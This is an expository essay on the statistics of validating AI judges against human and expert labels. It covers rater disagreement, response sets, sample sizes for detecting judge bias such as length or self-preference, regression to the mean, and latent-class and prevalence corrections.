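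### Whether disagreement counts as error

In 2000, industrial psychologists argued in the journal *Personnel Psychology* over how to use a widely cited estimate that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at 0.52 on average. Researchers were treating 0.52 as the reliability of one supervisor's ratings and using it to correct other correlations for measurement error.

Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon argued in *Interrater Correlations Do Not Estimate the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* that a correlation between raters equals reliability only if the raters are interchangeable, differing only through random error. They argued that supervisors aren't interchangeable because they see employees in different situations, have different relationships with them and may have different goals when rating them. These influences are systematic, and some reflect real differences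 in what the employee did. Murphy and DeShon wanted researchers to model the sources of variation separately, as generalizability theory does, before calling any of them error.

Frank Schmidt, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones replied to Murphy and DeShon in *Reliability Is Not Validity and Validity Is Not Reliability*. They argued that researchers want to measure an employee's job performance. For that purpose, any part of a supervisor's rating that another equally qualified supervisor wouldn't reproduce is measurement error, even if it is stable and has an explanation. They thought Murphy and DeShon had confused reliability, which is how far another rater would reproduce the ratings, with validity, which concerns what the ratings measure.

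The choice affects the results. Suppose a hiring test correlates at 0.25 with one supervisor's ratings. Dividing by the square root of the ratings' reliability, 0.52, gives a corrected correlation of 0.35. If half of the remaining 48 per cent of the variance were legitimate information that only this supervisor had, the reliability would be 0.76 and the corrected correlation only 0.29.

Schmidt and colleagues have the better argument when any qualified rater should be able to assess the quality being labeled, such as whether a reply gives the right dose. Murphy and DeShon's objection is stronger when experts have different information or legitimately value different things. If a cardiologist and a family doctor grade a reply about chest pain, averaging their labels may discard information that only one of them had.

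### When more than one label is reasonable

A single expert may also find two labels reasonable. A comment can be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but most labelling tasks require one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters instead for every label they consider reasonable, called a *response set*.

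Suppose people read two comments, and those who would accept either label choose "toxic" half the time when they have to pick one:

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept only "toxic" | 20% | 35% |
| Would accept only "not toxic" | 50% | 65% |
| Would accept either | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 35% | 35% |
| Consider "toxic" reasonable | 50% | 35% |

If a platform removes comments that at least 40 per cent of people could reasonably call toxic, it should remove A and keep B. But the single labels are identical, so the platform can't use them to tell the two cases apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to recover the response sets from single labels unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels are reasonable.

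This can distort the choice of judge. A judge might have the same response sets as the humans for comment A but pick "not toxic" whenever it would accept either label. It would then call the comment toxic only 20 per cent of the time and seem to disagree with the humans. Another judge could match their 35 per cent for a different reason and look better.

In tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen by their agreement with single labels performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges chosen using response sets. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by single labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by single labels, but its decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small's.

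These human decisions were partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only single human labels, so Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets from the models and varied their assumptions about the humans, mainly how often a person who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. The best single-label measure, which compares the whole distribution of labels instead of the majority label, did almost as well as response sets until that share reached about 20 to 30 per cent. The 31 per cent is therefore the size of a possible error, and we would need real human response sets to know how common such errors are.

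The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. For developers who already have single labels, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both a single label and a response set for each item in a small subset, then using these to estimate the response sets for the rest. In their simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

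### What discussion adds and what it hides

Developers often deal with disagreement by having the experts discuss it or asking someone else to decide, which is called *adjudication*. This can correct slips and expose bad criteria. In the Japanese study, over a third of the problems corrected during quality control were defects in the original HealthBench criteria. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first aid, and one set of criteria both rewarded and penalised stopping a medicine.

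Agreement reached through discussion is not evidence of accuracy. Suppose two experts each choose correctly between two labels 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 64 per cent of items, both will be wrong on 4 per cent, and they will disagree on 32 per cent. If they always settle on the right label for the disputed items, 96 per cent of the final labels will be correct. If they always adopt the more confident expert's label, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy, only 80 per cent will be correct. They agree on every item after the discussion in both cases, and resolving only the disputed items can't correct the 4 per cent that both experts got wrong.

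Adjudication also changes how a judge compares with the experts. The two Japanese physicians disagreed on 24.4 per cent of the items whose text was the same for both. Because there were only two possible labels, the panel had to side with one physician each time. On average, the physicians would match the final labels about 88 per cent of the time, even if the panel had settled every dispute at random.

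The two physicians' actual macro F1 against the final labels was 0.858 and 0.898, slightly above the best judge's 0.851. All nine judges had scored above 0.756, the macro F1 between the two physicians. Neither comparison is fair. In the comparison with 0.756, the judges were scored against cleaner labels than the physicians were. The comparison on the final labels favours the physicians because their own labels helped to produce the final ones.

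Experts who see a judge's score before giving their opinion are not independent of it either. In the business benchmark, annotators rated 96 per cent of the automated grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable, although their own earlier scores had been within ten points of the judge's only 40 per cent of the time. Some may have thought a score more than ten points from their own was still defensible, but accepting a score is a much weaker test than arriving at it independently.

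The NeurIPS experiments show that agreement within a group may not extend to other groups. Reviewers on each committee could discuss a paper before the decision, but the two committees still disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. To measure the reliability of adjudicated labels, a developer would need a second panel to label some of the same items from scratch.

*TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a tool for group labelling, recommends that graders score everything before they discuss it, without seeing each other's scores. Developers should keep these first labels as well as the final ones, because correcting for human error requires independent ratings.

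## Whether expert labels can expose a subtle bias

An AI judge may be exactly as strict as the experts on average and still favour a certain kind of work, such as long answers, essays on one topic or text written by its own developer's models. Psychometricians call severity that changes with a feature of the work *differential rater functioning*. With expert labels, we can estimate it as the difference between two gaps:

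bias = (average of judge − expert on work with the feature) − (average of judge − expert on work without it)

If a judge scores long answers 0.5 points above the experts and short answers 0.2 points above them, its bias toward length is 0.3 points. Making the judge half a point stricter overall would change the gaps to 0 and −0.3, but the difference would still be 0.3. A real difference in quality between long and short answers doesn't affect the result either, as long as it changes the judge's scores and the experts' scores by the same amount.

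For a feature that varies continuously, such as word count, we can regress the difference between the two labels (judge − expert) on the feature. The slope is the bias per unit of the feature.

### A bias that agreement statistics miss

The AI scores in Kishore's simulation were built to favor long responses, yet they still met the usual thresholds for automated scoring. Averaged over four prompts and three models, their correlation with the average of three human raters was 0.88, their weighted kappa with individual raters was 0.72, and the mean AI score differed from the mean human score by only 0.01 standard deviations.

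The regression revealed the AI judges' preference for longer responses. For each additional standard deviation of length (9.5 words), the AI scores rose 0.23 points more than the human scores, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.32. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judges would therefore favour a 50-word response over a 12-word one by about 0.9 points more than the human raters would.

The averages matched because the bias raised the scores of long responses and lowered those of short ones. The bias also barely lowered the correlation, because length explained only a fifth of the variance in the difference between judge and human scores, and that variance was already small. We calculate from Kishore's figures that completely removing the length preference would raise the correlation only from 0.88 to about 0.89.

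Researchers sometimes compare how strongly each rater's scores correlate with length instead. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had open models score nearly 40,000 essays from three collections and reported these correlations for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Collection | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
|---|---|---|
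| ASAP 2.0 (one overall score) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (three traits) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (six traits) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The paper concludes that on ASAP 2.0 the model avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality, but the correlations can't establish this. Random errors in the model's scores would also lower their correlation with length, even if the model rewarded length as much as the humans did.

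Slopes are more informative. On ASAP 2.0, the human scores had a standard deviation of 1.01, so they rose by about 0.72 points per standard deviation of essay length. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 or 0.91, depending on the prompt, so they rose by only 0.34 or 0.43 points. The model therefore gave long essays less credit than the humans did. But if the long essays were better, the model may have underrated good work, and the humans may have had no length bias.

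### How many labels a small bias requires

Random errors by the experts don't shift the estimated bias if they are unrelated to the feature. An expert who is equally likely to overrate and underrate a long answer adds nothing to the average gap for long answers. The errors do make the estimate less precise, and we can work out how many items a study needs to compensate:

1. Let v be the variance of judge − expert within each group. If half of n items have the feature, the average gap in each group has a variance of v/(n/2), or 2v/n.
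2. The variances of the two averages add up, so the estimated bias has a variance of 4v/n and a standard error of 2√(v/n).
3. In a two-sided 5 per cent test, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 per cent chance of this, the true bias must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total.
4. Setting the bias equal to 2.80 × 2√(v/n) and solving for n gives the sample size:

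n = 31.4 × v / bias²

Suppose the judge's errors have a variance of 0.3, each expert's errors have a variance of 0.5, and the errors are all independent. With one expert rating per item, v, the variance of the difference between the judge's score and the expert rating, is 0.8. Averaging three expert ratings per item reduces the variance of the expert error to 0.5/3 and v to 0.47.

| True bias, in points | Items with one rating each | Items with three ratings each | Total ratings with three each |
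|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 628 | 366 | 1,099 |
| 0.1 | 2,512 | 1,465 | 4,396 |
| 0.05 | 10,048 | 5,861 | 17,584 |

Detecting a bias half as large requires four times as many items. These numbers are far larger than the few hundred labels in many validation studies. Expert labeling is also slow. The graduate-level annotators recruited by Feng and colleagues averaged 7.3 minutes comparing two answers that differed clearly in quality and 10.4 minutes when the answers were similar. At those speeds, 2,512 comparisons would take about 305 to 435 hours.

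If ratings are the main cost, labelling more items is better than labelling the same items repeatedly. Collecting three ratings per item cuts the number of items needed by 42 per cent but raises the number of ratings by 75 per cent, because repeated ratings don't reduce the judge's own errors. Even with unlimited ratings of each item, the study would need 942 items to detect a bias of 0.1.

Rating the same items again makes more sense when new items are scarce or expensive. With these error variances, a second rating per item saves money only if obtaining and preparing a new item costs more than 1.2 times as much as one rating. A developer who wants to know how large the experts' errors are still needs two ratings on some items.

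Detecting a bias takes a larger sample when the feature is rare. If only a tenth of the items have the feature, the study needs 2.8 times as many items in total, or about 7,000 for a bias of 0.1. A developer who can choose which items to label should therefore include more items with the rare feature.

The calculation also assumes the experts are equally strict with both groups. If the strictest experts labelled most of the long answers, the judge would appear to favour length. Assigning items to experts at random prevents this, except for chance imbalances when there are few experts.

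### An undecided case

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small sample can leave unsettled whether an AI judge is biased. In the study, 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. To test whether it favoured work made with GPT models, three people scored a sample of 54 submissions per task without knowing which model had helped.

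GPT-5 scored the GPT submissions 0.33 points above the human average and the Claude submissions 0.15 points above it, so its estimated bias toward GPT submissions was 0.18 points (p = 0.07). Morabito and colleagues report that this bias was not significant, but that doesn't show it was absent. If the test compared 27 participants from each family, as their other figures suggest, the p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.02 to 0.38. Detecting a true bias of 0.18 with 80 per cent power would have required about 125 participants in total.

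In the full study, GPT-5 scored the GPT submissions 0.15 points higher on average than the Claude ones, and the difference was significant. A bias of 0.18 could account for the whole difference. The study's main findings are safer, because they concern how capable each model was and how the experimenters had described it. Both were balanced across the two families, and adding a term for model family didn't change the estimates.

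Estimating how much the gap between judge and human scores differs between two groups also takes many more essays than estimating a judge's overall severity. Kucia and colleagues looked for the smallest number of essays needed for a 95 per cent interval around the average gap to exclude zero. With a detailed scoring guide, Llama 3.1 70B scored ASAP 2.0 essays 0.05 points too low on average, and detecting this took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other. Estimating a difference between two groups of equal size with the same precision would take four times as many essays in total, or about 2,100 to 5,800.

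### Biases that judges and experts share

Larger samples don't help when the experts have a bias of their own. Suppose the judge adds some amount to the true score of long answers, and the experts add another amount. The true score cancels when we subtract one score from the other, and we are left with:

estimated bias = judge's bias − experts' bias

| Judge's extra points for length | Experts' extra points for length | Estimated bias |
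|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

If the judge and the experts both reward length by 0.3 points, the estimate of the judge's bias will be close to zero however many answers they score. With 2,512 answers and the error variances above, the 95 per cent interval would be about ±0.07, which looks like strong evidence that the judge is unbiased. If the experts reward length more than the judge does, the judge will appear to penalise it. An unbiased judge will appear to favour long answers if the experts mark them down.

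AI judges could plausibly share human raters' biases because developers train models on human judgments. *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets* (Wind, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) found that when the human ratings used to train essay-scoring systems contained effects such as severity or centrality, the systems' scores could reproduce them. *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018) uses raters' written comments to identify scores that may be biased, and proposes leaving those essays out of the training data. If a developer trains a system on one group's ratings and then validates it against the same group, any bias the system learned from them will look like accuracy.

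Language models learn from much broader human feedback, but people's preferences can still affect them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either confidently or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors in the answers, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in confident answers than in cautious ones.

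The researchers who proposed the hypothesis also produced the careful labels, and they acknowledge that these labels aren't strictly unbiased. Still, if crowdworkers trust confident answers too much, a judge that has learned the same bias will agree with them, and a developer who uses the crowdworkers' labels as the standard will underestimate that bias or miss it.

Training on human preferences may also teach models this habit, but that is less certain. In the same study, people's ratings of an answer's assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with their ratings of its quality. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. But Hosking and colleagues compared only a few models, which differed in other ways too, and they call this evidence preliminary. The evidence also concerns how models write rather than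 how they judge.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tests whether 47 features of an answer, such as its length, creativity and fluency, predict the gap between human and AI judgments. People rewarded creative and engaging answers more than the AI judges did. Many of the same features predicted the gap for different AI judges, which the paper attributes to similar training data and methods.

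A bias in the human labels could also explain why all the judges show a similar gap, because every judge was compared with the same labels. Adding more judges can't show which explanation is right. The method also can't find features that people and AI judges overvalue equally, since these don't create a gap.

### Hate speech about different groups

The many-facet Rasch model can include differential rater functioning by subtracting one more term, an *interaction*, which is one rater's additional severity toward work with one feature. In the hate speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol, a severe rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful. With an interaction of 0.4 for comments about one religion, the rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers would be e^−0.4, or about 0.67, times what their overall severity predicts.

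Sachdeva and Boudol estimated this term for nine models and 14 groups defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion or sexuality. They used 5,990 comments, each rated by at least four people, at least 75 per cent of whom agreed on a single target group. As in their severity analysis, they fixed the comments' scores at the human values.

Of the 126 interactions, 82 were significant. Even a test with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would produce only about 13 by chance. The main patterns were:

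- All nine models were quicker to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted.
- Most models were also quicker to find it in comments about Jewish people.
- Models were generally slower to find it in comments about gay people.
- For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally slower and the less capable ones quicker.

A developer who checked only agreement would probably have been satisfied. On a separate set of 70 comments, the models' average weighted kappa with the median human answer was between 0.70 and 0.92 on every question. However, with thousands of comments, even a small interaction can be statistically significant, so we can't tell from the count of 82 how many of the biases would matter in practice.

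We also can't tell from the human scale whether the models or the people are biased. If people underrated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, an unbiased model would appear too quick to call those comments hateful. Safety training might equally have made the models oversensitive. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier research in which people labelled comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with, so the human scores may depend partly on who rated the comments about each group.

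Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to this problem. If the human scores for one group were too low by 0.3 logits, every model's interaction for that group would shift by the same 0.3, and the differences between models wouldn't change. Human bias alone therefore can't explain why more and less capable models differed on comments about Black people, but we still don't know which models were closer to the truth. The result for Muslims is harder to interpret, because all nine models differed from the human scores in the same direction.

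Sachdeva and Boudol could identify the source of another bias. When they reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to call comments hateful, and their odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighbouring answers rose by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. The comments and their human scores were the same in both conditions, so a bias in the human scores can't explain the change. Experiments that edit one feature of the work being judged use the same logic.

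### Sorting work by a noisy score

Developers may also want to know whether a judge treats good and bad work differently. Checking this by sorting the work by expert score and averaging judge − expert in each band can make a perfect judge look biased.

Suppose one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.64, and a judge always gives the true score. Among essays that the expert scored 2 points below average, the true scores will be only about 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 points below average, because the expert underrated many of them. The judge will therefore seem 0.72 points too lenient. Among essays that the expert scored 2 points above average, the judge will seem 0.72 points too strict. This is *regression to the mean*, and it looks just like centrality, although the judge has made no mistakes.

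More essays would only give a more precise estimate of the false pattern, but in this case more ratings per essay do help. With three experts per essay, reliability rises to 0.84 and the apparent error falls from 0.72 points to 0.32.

Regression to the mean could explain much of the pattern in Sunkavalli's audit, where the AI judges seemed lenient with the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and strict with the strongest. The average gap between judge and human scores changed by 278 points between those two fifths. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, so if they were roughly normally distributed, the averages of the top and bottom fifths were about 2.8 standard deviations, or 504 points, apart. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.64, regression to the mean would account for about 36 per cent of that distance, or 181 of the 278 points. With a reliability of 0.45,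 it would account for nearly all 278. Each essay had only one human score, so we can't tell which reliability is closer to the true one.

Sunkavalli's check on the English essays avoids this problem by sorting the essays by the first rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the second rater's. If the two raters' errors are independent, the second rater is no more likely to have underrated the essays in the bottom band than any others. In the example, a second expert's scores for the low band would average 1.28 points below the mean, the same as the perfect judge's, so the false gap would disappear.

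Sunkavalli also ran a placebo test, with the first rater in the judge's place. Because this rater's own errors had determined the sorting, regression to the mean should make the rater score higher than the second rater in the top bands and lower in the bottom ones, which is the opposite of compression.

On the two essay sets where the judges compressed the scale, the placebo went in the opposite direction, as expected. All eleven judges showed compression on both sets, with median slopes of −0.72 points on a 5-point range and −3.28 points on a 12-point range. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the direction reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 points on a 25-point range. Some judges therefore treat good and bad essays differently from human raters, but a developer can't assume that a pattern found on one kind of essay will hold for another.

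### Comparing work with equal expert scores

Regression to the mean can also create a false bias toward a particular author. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested *self-bias*, which they define as the extra score a judge gives to its own answers compared with equally good answers by other models. They fitted a regression of this form:

judge's score = constant + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

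The constant varies by judge and criterion to allow for differences in severity. The self-bias term applies only when a judge scores its own answer, and the family term applies only when it scores a related model's answer.

Unlike the simple difference between gaps, the regression's slope allows for a judge that uses a narrower scale than people do. Suppose a judge's scores rise by only 0.8 points for every point of true quality, and its own answers are half a point better than other models'. The judge will score them only 0.4 points higher, so the simple difference will make it seem biased against itself by 0.1 points.

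Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and then judge the answers. Three trained people also scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six criteria, and the regression used the average of their scores. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

However, the regression treats the human average as an exact measure of quality. Suppose a judge always gives the true score, its own answers are half a point better than the others, and the human scores have a reliability of 0.6. Noise in the human scores will flatten the estimated slope from 1 to 0.6. The regression will then predict that the judge scores its own answers only 0.3 points higher, and count the remaining 0.2 points as self-bias. Subtracting the gap in human scores from the gap in the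 judge's scores would correctly give zero.

This could matter here because the human raters' Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28. If we treat that as the reliability of one person's scores, the average of three people's scores has a reliability of about 0.54. Nearly half of any real difference in quality could then appear as self-bias. All three raters gave the same score 81 per cent of the time, so they agreed more than alpha suggests. But nearly all the scores were high, so they contain little information about which answers are better.

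Noise of this kind would make strong models seem to favour their own answers and weak models seem to do the opposite. This matches the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model that also favoured its own answers, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

With three human scores per answer, researchers can estimate how reliable the average score is and correct the regression slope for it, but this removes only the effect of random error. If the raters liked GPT-4o's style for reasons unrelated to quality, the regression would still count that preference as quality, and a judge that shared it would appear less biased than it is.

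## Getting more from imperfect labels

Developers can prevent some errors in human labels by planning who rates what, and correct others afterwards with statistics. Most of the corrections also depend on that planning, because they work only if the raters' assignments overlapped or the labelled sample was random.

### Planning who rates what

Training raters is worthwhile because it makes them more consistent, though some remain stricter than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that testing companies use large pools of experienced raters, so a few unusual people have little effect. AI developers often hire a small group for a short project, so one very strict rater can shift the results noticeably.

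A strict rater does the most harm when they mostly score answers from one system or answers that share one feature. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and one of two raters scores everything half a point lower than the other. If the strict rater scores 80 of the first chatbot's 100 answers and 20 of the second's, the first will average 0.3 points lower. Random assignment prevents this on average, but it is safer to have each rater score both chatbots' answers to the same questions, because their strictness then cancels out of the comparison.

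Raters also need to overlap in the outputs they score, or we can't use the Rasch model to compare their severities. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, but they warn that repeated ratings alone aren't enough. If one team scores all the medical answers and another scores all the legal ones, we can't compare the two teams even if every answer has five ratings.

The number of raters matters separately from the number of ratings. If raters' severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and four people share the work equally, severity alone gives the average score a standard error of at least 0.25 points, however many answers they score. With 25 people, that minimum falls to 0.1. This matters when a developer compares an average with a fixed pass mark, because severity doesn't cancel out in that comparison.

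Whether to buy more items or more ratings per item depends on how the developer will use the scores. For averages, new items are usually the better purchase, as they were for detecting a bias. Zhu and colleagues found the same on MT-Bench when they compared their rotating judges with two other ways of spending five calls per question. The table shows how often each way put a different model first from the one that the full panel preferred:

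| Use of five calls | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| Five answers from the model, each scored by a different judge in rotation | 20% |
| One answer, scored by all five judges | 27% |
| Five answers, each scored by a judge picked at random | 33% |

Rotation did best because it provided new answers and gave each judge an equal share of the work. More ratings per item are worth collecting when the decision is about a single item, such as a pupil's mark or the reference score of an anchor essay.

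### Re-ranking 19 summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried correcting human labels for rater effects after the labels had been collected. They used the 639 news summaries mentioned earlier, which 15 trained people had scored for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources. Seventeen were models, some trained on human feedback and others on example summaries. The other two were human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article.

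Agreement between raters was modest. Among the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. Most raters were close to average in severity, but three were fairly strict, and one of them also gave scores clustered near the middle of the scale.

The researchers then fitted a many-facet Rasch model with a severity and a separate set of thresholds for each rater. In the raw averages, the best model was T5, which had learned from example summaries, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment for rater differences, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems' quality because some systems had lenient raters and others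 had strict ones.

I don't think the evidence supports that conclusion yet. Most raters scored all 19 systems' summaries of each article they saw, so the raw averages should already have been fairly balanced. Some of the change also appeared before any adjustment for raters, because one of the systems trained on human feedback moved from third to second when the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model with no rater terms.

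A more serious problem is that they fitted the Rasch model separately for each system, because they could not estimate a joint model. Comparing the results assumes that all 19 fits share the same zero and unit, which separate fits don't guarantee. Many of the estimates of how raters used the scale also came from small samples.

The adjustment makes further assumptions that a joint fit would also make. It treats a rater's low scores as strictness whenever the other raters scored the same work higher, so it would discount even a rater who noticed a real fault the others missed. It also takes the average rater as the standard.

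No outside measure of quality shows that the new ranking is better than the old one, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. A useful check would be to hold back some raters and see whether the raw or the adjusted scores better predict the scores those raters gave. If the adjusted scores did, that would show that the adjustment had removed noise, although the held-back raters could still share a bias with the rest.

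### Estimating a hidden correct label

Rasch models suit graded scores. When each item has one correct category, developers can instead treat that category as hidden and estimate it together with the raters' error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced such a method for patients' medical records, where the true answer to a question is often unavailable. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, describes two alternating calculations. With a first guess to start them off, the algorithm is:

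1. Guess the correct label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each rater gives each label to items of each kind. Also calculate how common each kind is.
3. Use these rates to work out the probability of every possible label for every item, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when they barely change.

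In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to a category is proportional to:

share of items in the category × probability of each rater's vote if the item belongs to it

Suppose half of all answers deserve a pass. Rater A is right 95 per cent of the time, and B and C are each right 60 per cent of the time. If A passes an answer and the other two fail it, the odds that it deserves a pass are:

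(0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60) × (0.40/0.60) = 8.4 to 1

The probability of a pass is therefore 89 per cent, although a majority vote would have failed the answer. The method also tracks each rater's false passes and false fails separately. If a lenient rater passes nearly everything, that rater's passes count for little and their fails count for a lot.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

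Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that even two tests can be enough to estimate their error rates. The researcher applies both tests to two populations with different disease prevalence. Each population gives four combinations of results, whose shares add up to 1, so three of the shares are independent. The six independent shares from the two populations are just enough to estimate six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the prevalence in each population.

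A developer could try this with an expert and an AI judge, using one set of answers from a weak model and one from a strong model. But one assumption of the method is that each test has the same error rates in both populations (*Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, 2005). That assumption may well fail here, since a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. In the study of Chinese medical cases, physicians agreed much less about some models' replies than about others'.

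In 2002, Richard Patz and colleagues published the *hierarchical rater model* for ordered scores. It assumes that every essay has an ideal score and that each rater's scores vary around it, shifted up or down by that rater's severity. It also links the ideal scores to the pupil's ability. The many-facet Rasch model treats every rating as new evidence about the pupil, so if fifty people rate one essay, its estimate of the pupil's ability will appear far too precise. In the hierarchical model, the extra ratings make only the essay's ideal score more certain. Similarly, fifty ratings of one chatbot answer reveal little about the chatbot's other answers.

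### Two raters with the same bias

Dawid and Skene's method can estimate raters' accuracy without any correct labels because it assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. Under that assumption, raters who often agree with the others must usually be right. If two raters share a bias, they may agree because of it, and the method will wrongly count that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

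Suppose three raters label 100 answers, half of which are good. Rater A is always right. B and C pass every long answer and fail every short one.

| Answers | Number | A's vote | B's and C's votes | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 40 | pass | pass | pass |
| Good and short | 10 | pass | fail | fail |
| Bad and long | 20 | fail | pass | pass |
| Bad and short | 30 | fail | fail | fail |

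The majority vote always matches B and C, so in step 2 they appear to make no mistakes. A seems to fail 20 of the 60 answers that deserve a pass and to pass 10 of the 40 that don't. B and C therefore decide every label in step 3, and the algorithm stops with 30 labels wrong.

More rounds or more answers of the same kind won't help, because the wrong labels fit the votes perfectly. With the correct labels, the algorithm would estimate that B and C each fail 20 per cent of good answers and pass 40 per cent of bad ones. If their errors were independent, as the algorithm assumes, B and C would disagree on about 40 of the 100 answers, but they never do.

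This example is extreme, but weaker dependence also makes the raters who share errors look too accurate and the others not accurate enough. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, examined how such dependence affects estimates for medical tests. Dependence is hard to detect with only three raters and two labels. The votes provide seven independent numbers and the model has seven unknowns, so no information is left to test the assumption that the raters' errors are independent.

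AI judges from different companies don't make independent errors either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right answer in 91 to 93 per cent of pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Weaker models can add a lot of independent evidence but only a little accuracy. When the researchers added five open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3 per cent.

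Dawid and Skene's probabilities can still help to find doubtful verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) used them as one of several ways to rank the verdicts of 17 AI judges on paired chatbot answers by certainty. The majority vote was wrong on 34 per cent of all the pairs and on 22 per cent of the half with the highest certainty under Dawid and Skene's method. A developer could send the other half to people, but 22 per cent is still a high error rate for verdicts accepted without human review.

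In the three-rater example, independently checking a few answers would show which rater is accurate. If someone carefully established the correct labels for 20 random answers, A would be right about all of them, while B and C would each be wrong on about six. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small trusted set to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

### Correcting a judge's average

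Developers often want only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. They can have an AI judge label thousands of answers, have people label a small random sample, and use the human labels to correct the judge's average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides the methods for doing this into those that model the judge's error rates and those that don't.

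Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction of the first kind in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An AI judge makes *false accepts* when it passes bad answers and *false rejects* when it fails good ones. Its observed pass rate is:

observed = true rate × (1 − false reject rate) + (1 − true rate) × false accept rate

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

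true rate = (observed − false accept rate) / (1 − false accept rate − false reject rate)

In the science test described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1 per cent of those that were present. If a judge with these error rates passes 60 per cent of a new set, the estimated true rate is:

(0.60 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104 − 0.001) = 0.496/0.895 = 0.554

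The correction lowers the pass rate from 60 to about 55.4 per cent.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't model the error rates. It adds the average gap between human and judge to the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Suppose an AI judge passes 60 per cent of 10,000 answers. People then label 200 answers drawn at random from a similar set. They fail 11 that the judge passed and pass 1 that it failed, so their pass rate is 10/200, or 5 percentage points, lower than the judge's. Subtracting this gap from 60 per cent gives a corrected pass rate of 55 per cent.

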